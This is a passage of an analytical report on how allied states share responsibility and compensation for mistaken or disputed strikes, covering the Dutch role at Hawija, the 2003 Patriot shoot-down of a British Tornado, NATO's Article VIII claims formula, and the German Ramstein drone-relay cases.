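Several others had already agreed before the Dutch were formally asked. On 29 May a coalition board in Qatar validated the target. Three hours later the American general commanding the coalition approved it at a separate board in Kuwait and said he wanted the attack as soon as possible. Iraq also agreed, according to a former Iraqi defence minister who was a regional commander at the time. Dutch officers could attend some of the planning meetings, but they received the formal request only on 31 May, two days before the attack.

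### What the red-card holders had and lacked

Formally, the red-card holder was the commander of the Dutch detachment in Jordan. He had delegated the task to two pilots at the centre in Qatar, who had arrived on 11 and 18 May. Before that, one officer had done the job for about sixteen hours a day without a day off. The pilots could accept on their own any attack estimated to cause no civilian deaths. If the estimate was higher, they had to refuse or consult their commander, who could ask The Hague.

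The Dutch staff in Qatar who held the veto had the coalition's target package, its photographs and the Dutch rules of engagement, but no Dutch intelligence about the factory and nobody who could judge the quality of the American intelligence. The first Dutch intelligence specialist joined them only in mid-2016. Their legal adviser was in Jordan because the centre in Qatar restricted access for countries outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The alliance had partly lifted that restriction in February 2015. The Dutch found out in the spring, decided in May to move the lawyer, and got him to Qatar at the end of June, after the strike.

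The commander in Jordan was no better able to check, because his secure link to Qatar could not carry images. He told the Sorgdrager Commission that he left the assessment to his delegate and relied entirely on what the Americans had shared. The CIA's remark about the neighbourhood does not seem to have reached any of them. One red-card holder could not remember anyone mentioning the CIA in a discussion of a target, and believed there were no homes within a few hundred metres. The package sent to the pilots did not show where the residential areas were.

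Denmark, also a coalition member outside the Five Eyes, sent a red-card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when Denmark refused a mission, it was usually because the intelligence officer had found the evidence too weak. So a small ally could use its veto more effectively than the Dutch did, with only two more people.

The Dutch veto still had some effect. The plan first set the attack for 21:00. Both red-card holders objected because people in Hawija went outdoors at that hour to cool off and might walk home from the mosque through the industrial zone. The American planner resisted at first, since a new time meant rearranging the tanker aircraft, but then moved the attack to 23:58. The commission praised this as an extra precaution, though it addressed the danger the officers knew about, which was people in the street.

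The commission did not conclude that better information would have led the Dutch to refuse, and the Americans did not know how much explosive was in the sheds. A lawyer and an intelligence officer might have asked about the neighbourhood, and how anyone could predict the effect of bombing a store of unknown size. But a refusal would probably only have delayed the attack, because American aircraft could carry the same bombs.

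In 2020 the monitoring group Airwars, citing a senior military source, reported that another coalition country had refused the mission because it was too dangerous for civilians. The commission thought this implausible, since no third country had the bombs for it. It accepted that some allies might have asked for smaller weapons at an earlier meeting.

### What the damage estimate left out

The estimate covered the blast and fragments of the coalition's own bombs. It predicted damage to neighbouring buildings, the nearest about 12 metres from the target. It did not cover anything inside the target that might explode. American doctrine left that to the commander, who had to be aware of possible secondary explosions and judge the risk from experience.

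On the night of the strike, the 500-pound bomb was a dud. The first of the lighter bombs hit a fraction of a second later, and an explosion followed, larger than any the pilots had seen. Choosing smaller bombs had reduced the predicted deaths to zero, but it made little difference once the contents of the factory exploded.

Ministers later described the preparation as more thorough than it was. In May 2020 the defence minister told parliament that experts had separately assessed the effect of possible secondary explosions. The Sorgdrager Commission found no trace of such an assessment. The two red-card holders wondered whether the minister meant them, but said they had never made such an assessment. Officials at US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the Middle East, said they brought in such experts only for sensitive sites such as chemical plants.

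The zero at night is also doubtful because, while it makes sense if an industrial zone empties after dark, people both lived and worked in this one. Several property owners told the commission that displaced families were staying in the zone, though an Iraqi informant denied it. The commission could not establish whether the Americans had watched civilian life around the site or only the sheds.

### Four years of silence

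The pilots noted damage around the target in their report that night, but on the same form they answered "no" to questions about collateral damage and civilian casualties for each of the six bombs. A few hours later the detachment commander telephoned The Hague to say that civilians had probably died. The ministry shared this with only a small group. On 23 June 2015 the government told parliament that it knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq. The Sorgdrager Commission found that statement incorrect. PAX records that eight days before that statement, the defence minister had received an American report calling it "credible" that the strike had caused up to 74 deaths.

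The Dutch also depended on the Americans to investigate the strike. In Qatar the Americans offered to do this, and the red-card holders agreed because the Netherlands lacked the intelligence to do it alone. American officers concluded that the commanders had met their obligations under the law of armed conflict. From April 2017 the coalition included 70 civilian casualties from Hawija in its published statistics, but it did not list the incident itself until December 2019, a delay the US defence secretary attributed to an administrative error. Until then, the statistics did not show where these people had died or whose aircraft had killed them.

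The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed the Dutch role in October 2019, and the ministry confirmed it on 4 November. Survivors had not known for more than four years which country to hold responsible.

The ministry had told the commission that it no longer had the film a Dutch F-16 took over Hawija the morning after the strike, because someone had recorded over it. In March 2025, two months after the commission's report came out, the ministry found the film in its own archives. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out* (2025), an article on an American law and policy site, the film showed the industrial area "completely wiped out" and homes around it destroyed or badly damaged.

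*Brief van de minister van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), a letter to parliament, sets out the findings of three further inquiries that had reported by early 2026. One found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden the film, and thought the film had added little at the time because American drone images were sharper. Officials had shown the minister a compilation with parts of the film on 9 June 2015. The Sorgdrager Commission, which had reopened its work, was harsher than the first inquiry and concluded that everyone present must have realised that civilians had almost certainly died.

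The third inquiry cleared the detachment commander, whom the Sorgdrager Commission had criticised for leaving suspected casualties out of his formal report. He had followed the usual practice of recording only what someone had observed. Of more than 500 such reports from the first Dutch deployment, one mentioned suspected civilian casualties. If that was the practice, people could hardly have learned of suspected casualties from the reports, whoever wrote them.

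### The case in The Hague

Twenty-five survivors and relatives have sued the Dutch state, and the court in The Hague held its first hearing in October 2023. According to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the claimants say that the state took an unacceptable risk. They say it could have known that bombing a store of explosives might cause a second, much larger explosion, and that displaced people and several neighbourhoods were close by.

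The state says that the attack was lawful. It argues that the coalition had carefully studied the pattern of civilian life and had predicted only slight damage to one neighbouring building. Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2025), the government's reply to the Sorgdrager Commission, adds that the factory was a military target and that defeating the Islamic State group required destroying such factories. The government concedes that the Netherlands and its partners knew the site held explosives that might go off, but says that nobody could have expected the size of the explosion.

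The dispute is therefore mainly about what a careful attacker should have foreseen. The state's best evidence comes from Central Command officials, who told the Sorgdrager Commission that strikes on a great many bomb factories in Iraq and Afghanistan had never produced anything similar. But the Dutch had not systematically analysed those earlier strikes, and nobody had estimated how much explosive was stored at Hawija. An attacker that knows a store may explode but not how much it holds has a weak basis for predicting no deaths. However, the law requires only feasible precautions, and the court may decide that no feasible observation would have revealed the quantity.

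The court has not been able to test this properly. The state said it could not produce the target package or the estimates from similar attacks, because most of that material was secret and belonged to the United States. In an interim ruling, the judges said that a state claiming to have acted lawfully must supply information to support that claim. A different panel was to decide whether the state's reasons for secrecy were good enough, so the final judgment may still rest on an incomplete file. The Sorgdrager Commission left legality to the court, and the case was still pending when parliament debated Hawija in June 2026.

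An ally that withholds evidence can thus weaken its partner's defence as well as the victims' claim. In 2020 the Dutch defence minister asked Washington for unclassified copies of the American investigations into Hawija and a strike on Mosul. According to the commission, the US defence secretary declined because the Netherlands lacked the "appropriate security clearances". That April, NOS and NRC obtained redacted versions under the American freedom of information law.

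### Who has paid

The Netherlands has paid for projects in Hawija but has not compensated individuals for their losses. It spent 4,424,855 euros through two international agencies to clear rubble and repair farms and industrial infrastructure. The Sorgdrager Commission called this too late and too little. A later study by PAX and an Iraqi organisation, the Ashor Foundation, found that the victims had gained almost nothing concrete from the projects. The government has since promised another 10 million euros for the community, though some members of parliament pointed out that many survivors no longer live there.

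The cabinet did not apologise to the victims until March 2025, when it did so in writing. The defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in person in Hawija on 15 January 2026 but still maintained that the attack had been lawful.

On 25 June 2026 his successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, again refused individual payments. Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports that she said they would set a precedent, would be difficult to carry out and could prove arbitrary. The government had argued earlier that after ten years it was almost impossible to establish who had lost what, or to exclude supporters of the Islamic State group.

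Opposition members disputed this in the debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*. They said an Iraqi compensation office and the Ashor Foundation had files on the victims, and that the ministry had contacted neither. One proposed starting with families who hold a death certificate from the day of the attack. The practical objection is hard to accept for those families, at least.

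The fear of a precedent is not convincing either, since the Netherlands has already made voluntary payments without admitting liability, for instance in Afghanistan. In March 2026 the ministry acknowledged that a Dutch strike on a university building in Mosul in 2016 had killed seven civilians, and offered compensation to their next of kin. Mosul was easier in one respect, because investigators had to identify the victims in a single building rather than a whole district.

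The United States chose and approved the target but has borne few of the consequences. It investigated the strike and counted the dead, but the ministry's letters of 2025 and 2026 describe Dutch spending in Hawija and mention no American or coalition contribution. The survivors have sued only the Netherlands, and state immunity would almost certainly prevent a Dutch court from judging an American military decision. If the strike was unlawful, the American role might count as aid or assistance, or as something more, but the case in The Hague will not resolve that.

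### What the Dutch have changed

The main reform replaces the lone red-card holder with a team. Under the old system, an attack went ahead unless the officer stopped it. Now a national approval authority must consent to each attack, advised by at least a lawyer and an intelligence specialist. The Dutch first worked this way when their F-16s returned to Iraq in 2018, and the ministry has promised to make it standard. It wants the team to be based wherever the relevant information comes together, but admits that this depends on the partners. A support unit in the Netherlands is to help assess allied intelligence, and the government must tell parliament before a mission how far it will rely on information from allies.

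These changes would have mattered at Hawija, where people developed the target over six months, and they also apply to targets that software nominates. A red-card holder who receives a location, a label and a confidence score, without the images or reports behind them, is in much the same position as the Dutch in Qatar. The Danish example suggests that access to the evidence and a specialist who can question it would help. Neither would have revealed explosives that no sensor had measured, and a model trained on the same data would have missed them too. The Hawija strike is not evidence of whether software chooses targets better or worse than analysts do.

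The ministry also wants letters of intent with the countries it often fights alongside. Before a mission, partners would agree how to share intelligence, report suspected civilian casualties, investigate them and handle voluntary payments. The Mosul strike shows why partners need to agree on reporting. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm in*, American intelligence on the building was seven weeks old when the Dutch attacked, and the Islamic State members who had lived there had apparently left. Airwars reported the deaths to the US military in 2017, but Central Command judged the report "non-credible" and did not pass it on to the Dutch, who learned of it from journalists in 2023. Central Command has kept its finding even though Dutch investigators have since visited the site and spoken to witnesses.

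A letter of intent would probably not oblige an ally to give access to its files. The ministry rejected the idea of joining coalitions only if partners promise access to classified information, because that would rule out almost every mission. It has instead promised to weigh the risk and to tell parliament when it accepts that risk. The Dutch can now withhold consent when they know too little, but they have not said how much they need to know.

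## The 2003 Patriot shoot-down of a British jet and NATO's rules for sharing claims

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to base. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly. Patriot is an air-defence system with a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and guided missiles. The British had no chance to veto the shot, because a crew that thinks it is under attack doesn't ask an ally's permission to fire. Once the radar had detected the Tornado, the jet's best protection was its radio transponder, which was not working.

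### How the battery came to fire

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. At 02:48 local time on 23 March the Tornado, the second of a pair, was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer compared the flight profile of each radar track with stored criteria, and the descending jet matched those for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.

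The battery then queried the track through identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded signal to an aircraft and waits for its transponder to reply. It received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the jet's path changed.

Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found nothing wrong, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

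The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, which the board counted as a contributory factor. It is unclear how much the codes would have helped, because a power failure may have stopped the transponder from answering in either mode.

The crew also had little contact with other units. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous operation", meaning that the battery was working apart from other units, not that the computer fired by itself. It thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The poor connection may also explain the missing codes.

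### What the software did and what people had decided

The computer applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were wrong for this war. The people who set them had tried to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board said they should have based them much more closely on the known Iraqi threat. Commanders had approved rules of engagement that let the crew fire in self-defence when the computer classified a target as an anti-radiation missile. The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. Planners had set a return route to Ali Al Salem without accounting for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the Tornado kept to the published heights and speeds.

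A person decided to fire, but the crew had little to go on except the symbol and the missing reply. A rule that an officer must approve each attack, like Arland's in the invented case, would not have saved the Tornado.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, includes the shoot-down and reproduces a report from The Times, *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Patriot's classifier was simple by current standards because it followed criteria that people had written, so investigators could identify the criteria the Tornado had met and say that they were too broad. A trained model would have had no such list, and investigators would have had to test it on many similar tracks to learn why it had made the mistake.

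The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none of the nine did any damage. But Patriots were involved in two more incidents with coalition aircraft. According to FlightGlobal (2004), a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the jet.

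The Defense Science Board attributed the errors partly to the number of friendly aircraft. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, there were only those nine missiles but some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of occasions when a battery might observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, for example, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two mistaken attacks.

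The board recommended more operator control, which would help only if operators also had better information. It found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It also wanted the armed forces to fix Mode 4, which had performed very poorly in Iraq and had shown the same weakness in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

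British officers had some access to the people in charge. An American-led centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, and a senior RAF officer served in its command team. The American land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries, and liaison staff worked at both headquarters. Britain could therefore have asked about the classification criteria or the return route before the war. It is unclear from the board's published findings whether any British officer knew how broad the criteria were.

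### Who answered for the deaths

The United States punished nobody. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, the only faulty equipment that belonged to the British. The British board also listed the transponder, but as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and the way the US Army used it.

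The two countries did cooperate on the investigation. The British board had witness statements from American personnel and praised the US Army's help. But the inquiry took twelve months, partly because the British had trouble getting American technical data in a format they could use, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. The board still received far more help than the Dutch court did in the Hawija case. It also received more than a British inquest into the death of another serviceman in 2003, for which the US military refused to make two pilots available, as The Christian Science Monitor's *British verdict* records.

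At the October 2006 inquest into the deaths of Main and Williams, the coroner, Andrew Walker, called them "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He criticised the decision to put an isolated battery so close to a busy flight path, and said its crew had been inadequately trained. The board had called the crew fully trained but thought the training had concentrated on the wrong things. Walker gave a narrative verdict, which describes how a person died without choosing a label such as accident or unlawful killing. An English inquest cannot decide civil liability, so his criticism did not oblige anyone to pay compensation.

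The families' compensation is not public. The Ministry of Defence's *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams* (2003) says that the ministry will release no further details, at both families' request. Britain normally pays a lump sum and pensions to the dependants of service members killed in action, whoever killed them. BBC News' *Minister defends war widow benefits* (2003) gives the example of a married lance corporal with two children and five years' service, whose widow would get £26,748 at once and a long-term pension of £6,927 a year. The sums for the two officers' families would have been different.

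No public record shows an American payment to either family, though there was a precedent. In 1994 American fighters shot down two US helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board, including two British officers. Braid (1994) reports in *US offers cash over 'friendly fire' deaths* that Washington offered each British officer's family £66,000 without accepting liability. The Ministry of Defence described such payments as "extremely rare".

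The families would have had little chance of suing the United States. American law excludes claims arising from combat in wartime or from injuries in a foreign country, and a British court would almost certainly have granted immunity. A suit against their own government was more realistic, as another case shows. In March 2003 one British tank fired on another, killing two soldiers and wounding two. The law firm Leigh Day sued the Ministry of Defence for the family of one of the dead and for the two survivors, alleging poor training and equipment (Leigh Day, *Iraq*). The ministry pleaded combat immunity, which protects it from negligence claims over what happens in battle. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court let the case continue because the claims concerned decisions made well before the fighting.

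### The formula in Article VIII

The *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty regarding the Status* (1951), usually called the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, sets out how NATO members divide the cost of accidents on each other's territory. It distinguishes the sending state, to which a force belongs, from the receiving state (here called the host), where the force is stationed or passing through. Article VIII covers claims.

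One purpose of NATO's claims rules was to help civilians living near foreign bases. According to Hansard (1951), the record of the British Parliament, a member asked whether Britons injured by negligent American troops would have the same rights as those injured by British troops. The minister replied that the new agreement dealt satisfactorily with such claims.

Allies mostly do not charge each other for military losses. The first paragraph of Article VIII waives each state's claims for damage to property that its armed services own and use, if an ally's forces caused the damage while on duty in connection with the North Atlantic Treaty. The fourth paragraph waives each state's claims for the death or injury of its service members on duty. This second waiver covers the state's own claims, such as the cost of a pension, and is not worded to cover the family's claims.

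A British minister told Parliament that a party guilty of recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence bears the whole cost of damage to military property (Hansard, 1997). Article VIII contains no such exception, though allies often write one into separate agreements for joint projects.

Civilians with a claim against a visiting force file it with the host country, which handles it as if its own forces had caused the damage. If the claim succeeds, the host pays in full and bills the sending states for their shares. A sending state that does not object within two months is taken to accept the proposed division. For the victim, this is as convenient as joint and several liability, because one state pays and the victim does not have to work out which ally did what.

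Suppose the same shoot-down happened during a NATO exercise in England and the wreckage destroyed private houses worth 10 million. Britain would waive its claims for the Tornado and its crew and pay the owners of the houses. If the United States alone was responsible, it would owe 75 per cent, or 7.5 million, and Britain would bear the other 2.5 million as host.

Suppose that a German battery in the exercise had passed the Americans a false track, so that both sending states were responsible and Britain was not. States that share responsibility pay equal amounts, and a host that is not at fault pays half as much as each of them. The United States and Germany would therefore pay 4 million each and Britain 2 million.

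| Who was responsible (amounts in millions) | United States | Germany | Britain, as host |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| United States and Germany | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| United States and Britain | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All three | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The equal-share rule also applies when nobody can tell which of the allied forces caused the damage. This would be useful for shared software, where an error might come from one partner's data, another's model or the way the two interact.

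### Why it did not apply in Iraq or Kuwait

The agreement covered neither Iraq nor Kuwait, where the Tornado came down. Article XX limits it to its parties' home territory and any overseas territories within the NATO area that they choose to add. A later agreement, published in Slovenia's official gazette Uradni list (1995), extends the same terms to countries in NATO's Partnership for Peace, but neither Iraq nor Kuwait belongs to it. The invasion was also not a NATO operation.

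Even on NATO territory, the formula applies mainly in peacetime. Under Article XV, the provisions on civilian claims do not apply to war damage in hostilities covered by the North Atlantic Treaty, but governments' waivers of claims against each other still do. In a war in Poland, allies could not claim compensation from each other for jets shot down by mistake, and a Polish family whose house was hit could not use the claims procedure.

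The coalition had a simpler system in occupied Iraq. Hansard (2004) records the British government explaining that it handled Iraqis' non-combat claims under an order of the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government. The order had each country handle claims against its own personnel under its own law. It did not cover combat losses or divide the cost of claims between partners.

### Paying without finding the cause

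Article VIII has led to compensation in at least one case where a criminal court found nobody guilty of the deaths. In 1998 a low-flying US Marine Corps jet cut a ski lift cable near Cavalese in Italy, killing twenty people. An American court martial acquitted the pilot of manslaughter, and the US Congress dropped a plan to compensate the families. Italy then paid about $1.9 million for each victim, and the United States reimbursed 75 per cent of that.

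Under the formula, the victim still needs a valid claim in the host's law, which may require proof of negligence, and the governments must still decide which of them were responsible. They do not have to decide how much each was at fault, because a state that contributed a tenth of the fault pays as much as one that contributed the rest.

This gives states rather odd incentives. In the English example, the Americans could cut their bill from 7.5 million to 5 million by showing that the British transponder had contributed, but they would save nothing on that claim by finding that their own classification criteria were the larger problem. They would owe nothing for the jet, whatever the cause.

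The 2003 case partly tests whether the waiver makes partners lose interest in the cause of an accident, because Britain bore the loss of its jet much as it would have under the waiver. Both countries still investigated thoroughly. Air forces want to keep their crews alive, and Patriot had also killed an American pilot. Mode 4 had gone unrepaired for years even though it endangered the Americans' own aircraft, so the waiver can hardly explain the neglect. Partners are probably more likely to lose interest when the victims are civilians, since none of them has lost its own people.

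### Three American jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, early in the American war against Iran, a partner's forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. It said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and it thanked Kuwaiti forces for their support.

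People familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, so a ground battery may not have been involved. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that allied pilots are trained to query an aircraft's transponder and, if it does not identify the aircraft as friendly, to look at the aircraft before firing. Kuwait was under Iranian attack at the time, and a drone had killed six American soldiers there the day before. If the suspicion is correct, a pilot made much the same mistake as the Patriot crew without a computer having labelled the targets as missiles, and taking the decision away from software would not have prevented it.

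Article VIII did not apply here either, because Kuwait is not a party. The United States and Kuwait have had a defence agreement since 1991, but its text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a similar waiver. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published findings or announced a payment. The United States has an interest in learning why it lost three jets, but it also has a reason to keep the answer private, because it relies on Kuwait for bases.

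On 4 December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 over the Middle East. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the Pentagon will now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire", including when the forces hit belong to an ally.

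## Ramstein and the duties of a state that hosts or informs another's strikes

Americans pilot armed drones over Yemen from the United States, but the curvature of the earth prevents them from sending signals directly to the aircraft. Their commands travel by fibre-optic cable to Ramstein, an American air base in south-western Germany, where a relay station passes them to the drone by satellite. Data from the drone returns the same way. Talmon (2021), in *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, adds that the drones typically take off from Djibouti. The strikes depend on equipment in Germany, though Germany neither chooses the targets nor fires.

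The German government knew what the Ramstein station was for before it was built. According to *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, a commentary by the German law professors Frau and Brunner (2026), the US Air Force told the German defence ministry about the project in April 2010 and again in November 2011. The Americans said they would also use the station to control armed drones abroad. Germany replied that it had no objection to the construction. That was probably Germany's best chance to set a limit, because the Americans still needed something from it.

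On 29 August 2012 an American drone struck the village of Khashamer in eastern Yemen. It killed a cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaeda, according to Alpmann Schmidt (2025), a German legal publisher. The cleric, Salem bin Ali Jaber, had preached against al-Qaeda.

His relatives sued in Germany and the United States. A judge in Washington dismissed the American suit in February 2016, ruling that the legality of the strike was a political question. In 2014 Yahoo News reported that a Yemeni security official gave the family a bag holding $100,000 in US banknotes, but the US government did not confirm that it had supplied the money.

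### From Cologne to Leipzig

Three Yemenis sued Germany in Cologne in October 2014 to make the government stop the use of Ramstein for strikes in Yemen. They relied on the right to life in the German constitution. German courts have long held that this right requires the state to protect people from others as well as not to kill them itself. The claimants therefore did not need to show that Germany was responsible for aid or assistance under international law, but they had to persuade the judges that the duty to protect extended to foreigners abroad who were threatened by another state.

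The Cologne court dismissed the case in 2015. It asked only whether the German government's view of the strikes was reasonable, and decided that it was.

The appeal court in Münster examined the strikes itself in its ruling of 19 March 2019. *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*, Rešlová's case study in the Red Cross's online casebook, reproduces the ruling in English. The judges accepted that the United States could in principle use armed drones in Yemen, since Yemen's government had consented and there was an armed conflict there. But they doubted that the United States attacked only fighters and people taking a direct part in the fighting. American officials described al-Qaeda and every group associated with it as one enemy in a potentially worldwide war, which the judges thought blurred the line between a fighter and a civilian supporter. They found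 weighty indications that at least some of the strikes were unlawful.

Even so, the Münster court left the relay open. It ordered Germany to satisfy itself that American practice in the claimants' region complied with international law and, if necessary, to press for compliance by means of its own choosing. That amounted to a duty to investigate. Germany's representatives had told the judges that they had no reliable information on whether the Americans allowed independent inquiries into questionable strikes.

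The Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig reversed this ruling on 25 November 2020. It held that a station that only transmits data does not connect Germany closely enough to a strike. Some part of the process in Germany must have a "relevant decision-making character". The judges added that the connection might exist if people or equipment at Ramstein also evaluated information, but the Münster court had made no finding on that.

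The Leipzig court also required proof of a pattern, based on the circumstances of actual strikes rather than suspicion or general statements by American officials. Talmon concludes that this made such claims practically impossible to win, since only the Americans have that information and the court thought it highly unlikely that they would provide it. The secrecy helped the German government, but in the Hawija case an ally's secrecy makes it harder for the Dutch state to defend itself.

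The third ground was that Germany had done enough in any event. It had held talks with Washington since 2016 at the latest and had obtained an assurance that the Americans neither launched nor controlled drones from Ramstein and respected German law there. The Leipzig judges would have found a breach only if the government had done nothing or had chosen obviously useless measures. The government did not have to confront Washington with a German reading of the law or consider ending the treaty under which the Americans use the base.

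The assurance that drones were not launched or controlled from Germany was a weak safeguard. The pilots were in the United States, so the assurance could be true even if every command passed through Ramstein.

The Leipzig test would produce a different result for some AI systems than for a cable and a dish, which only pass on what somebody else has decided. A model that ran in a German data centre and marked vehicles in drone video would be evaluating information, and the court said that technical processes, as well as human acts, could have the necessary decision-making character. On that reasoning, a host that let an ally install the model would come closer to being responsible, even if nobody in Germany ever looked at the model's output.

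### The two conditions of 2025

Two of the Yemenis took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 15 July 2025 the court rejected their complaint but held that Germany can owe a duty to foreigners abroad whom another state endangers.

The court held that Germany always has a general mandate to ensure that basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law remain protected, including in cases with a foreign element. Nobody can sue on that mandate alone, but it becomes a concrete duty, which an individual can invoke, when two conditions are met.

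The first is a sufficient connection to German state authority. German bodies must have made a specific contribution of some weight, which judges assess by looking at all the circumstances. This appears looser than the Leipzig test, because a contribution can carry weight without involving any decision.

The second condition is a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate the rules of humanitarian law or human rights law that protect life. Isolated violations are not enough, and past violations are only evidence of what may follow. Claimants can also cite the findings of international courts and the reports of human rights organisations as evidence.

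Accounts of the judgment differ on whether Ramstein met the first condition. Frau and Brunner read the court as saying that it did, because the relay was central to the strikes and the Americans had built it in Germany for that purpose. The osna.fm news report *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* says the court left Germany's responsibility open. Either way, the claim failed on the second condition. The court found the American interpretation of the law tenable and American practice consistent with that interpretation, so it saw no serious risk of systematic violations.

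The court held that judges must give great weight to the legal view of the German authorities in charge of foreign and security policy, provided that the view is tenable. Suppose that an ally bombs lorry drivers who carry supplies for an armed group. Many lawyers consider such drivers civilians, while others would treat them as part of the group. If the German government finds the second view tenable, a court will probably not count these strikes as violations when it decides whether violations are systematic, however many strikes there are.

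Alliance policy gave the government more freedom. The constitution allows Germany to join a system of collective security, and the court treated Germany's ability to act as an ally as a constitutional interest that judges must consider when they define the state's duties abroad. It also noted that allies normally trust each other to act lawfully.

Frau and Brunner are broadly sympathetic and find it unsurprising that the United States gets the benefit of the doubt, since German officers know from joint NATO exercises how American forces make decisions. But they wonder whether the present American administration will change that assessment, and whether a country outside the alliance would receive the same trust. According to *Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks* (2025), the German government argued in its defence that it had repeatedly obtained assurances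 from Washington.

Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) argues that the court missed a chance to let judges fully review the executive's view of international law. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported the claimants, complained in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that the court had failed to send a strong signal at a time when governments increasingly question whether international law binds them.

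The critics are right that the arrangement has a built-in bias, because a government that wants to keep its ally's base has an incentive to find the ally's reading of the law defensible. The court's caution about the facts is easier to accept, because the lower courts had not established what happened in individual strikes. No court, German or American, has decided whether the strike on Khashamer was lawful.

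### Gearbox parts for Israel

The Constitutional Court returned to the test on 3 February 2026, in a case brought by a Palestinian in Gaza. Israeli air strikes had killed his wife and daughter in February 2024 and his father and three of his brothers that December. He challenged two German export licences from October 2024 for goods worth about 4.5 million euros in total, mainly housings for tank gearboxes.

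BVerfG (2026) restates the Ramstein framework but leaves open whether either condition was met. The three judges held that even a state under a duty to protect normally chooses its own means. To succeed, the claimant had to show that only withdrawing these two licences could satisfy such a duty, and he had not. German export law required officials to consider the risk of unlawful use, and Germany was in constant contact with the Israeli government and had adjusted its licensing as the war went on. The German government also cited a binding promise from Israel, made in the same month as the licences, to use German equipment lawfully.

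This adds a third obstacle to the two conditions. A victim who proves both may still win only an order that the government take some action, and holding talks may be enough to comply. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), which comes from the organisation that backed both claims, objects that the court treated the existence of rules as proof that they worked. That objection seems justified, because the judges dismissed the complaint without checking whether officials had applied the rules properly to these two licences. Frau and Brunner, who view the court's reasoning much more favourably, were surprised that it again cited Germany's ability to function as an ally, since Israel has no alliance treaty with Germany.

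Germany set a condition of its own in August 2025, when it stopped issuing new licences for equipment that Israel could use in Gaza. It began considering applications again in November, after a ceasefire. Licences already granted were unaffected. Dutch judges have also had to consider how far a court may direct a supplier, in litigation over F-35 parts.

### Conditions on bases in the Iran war

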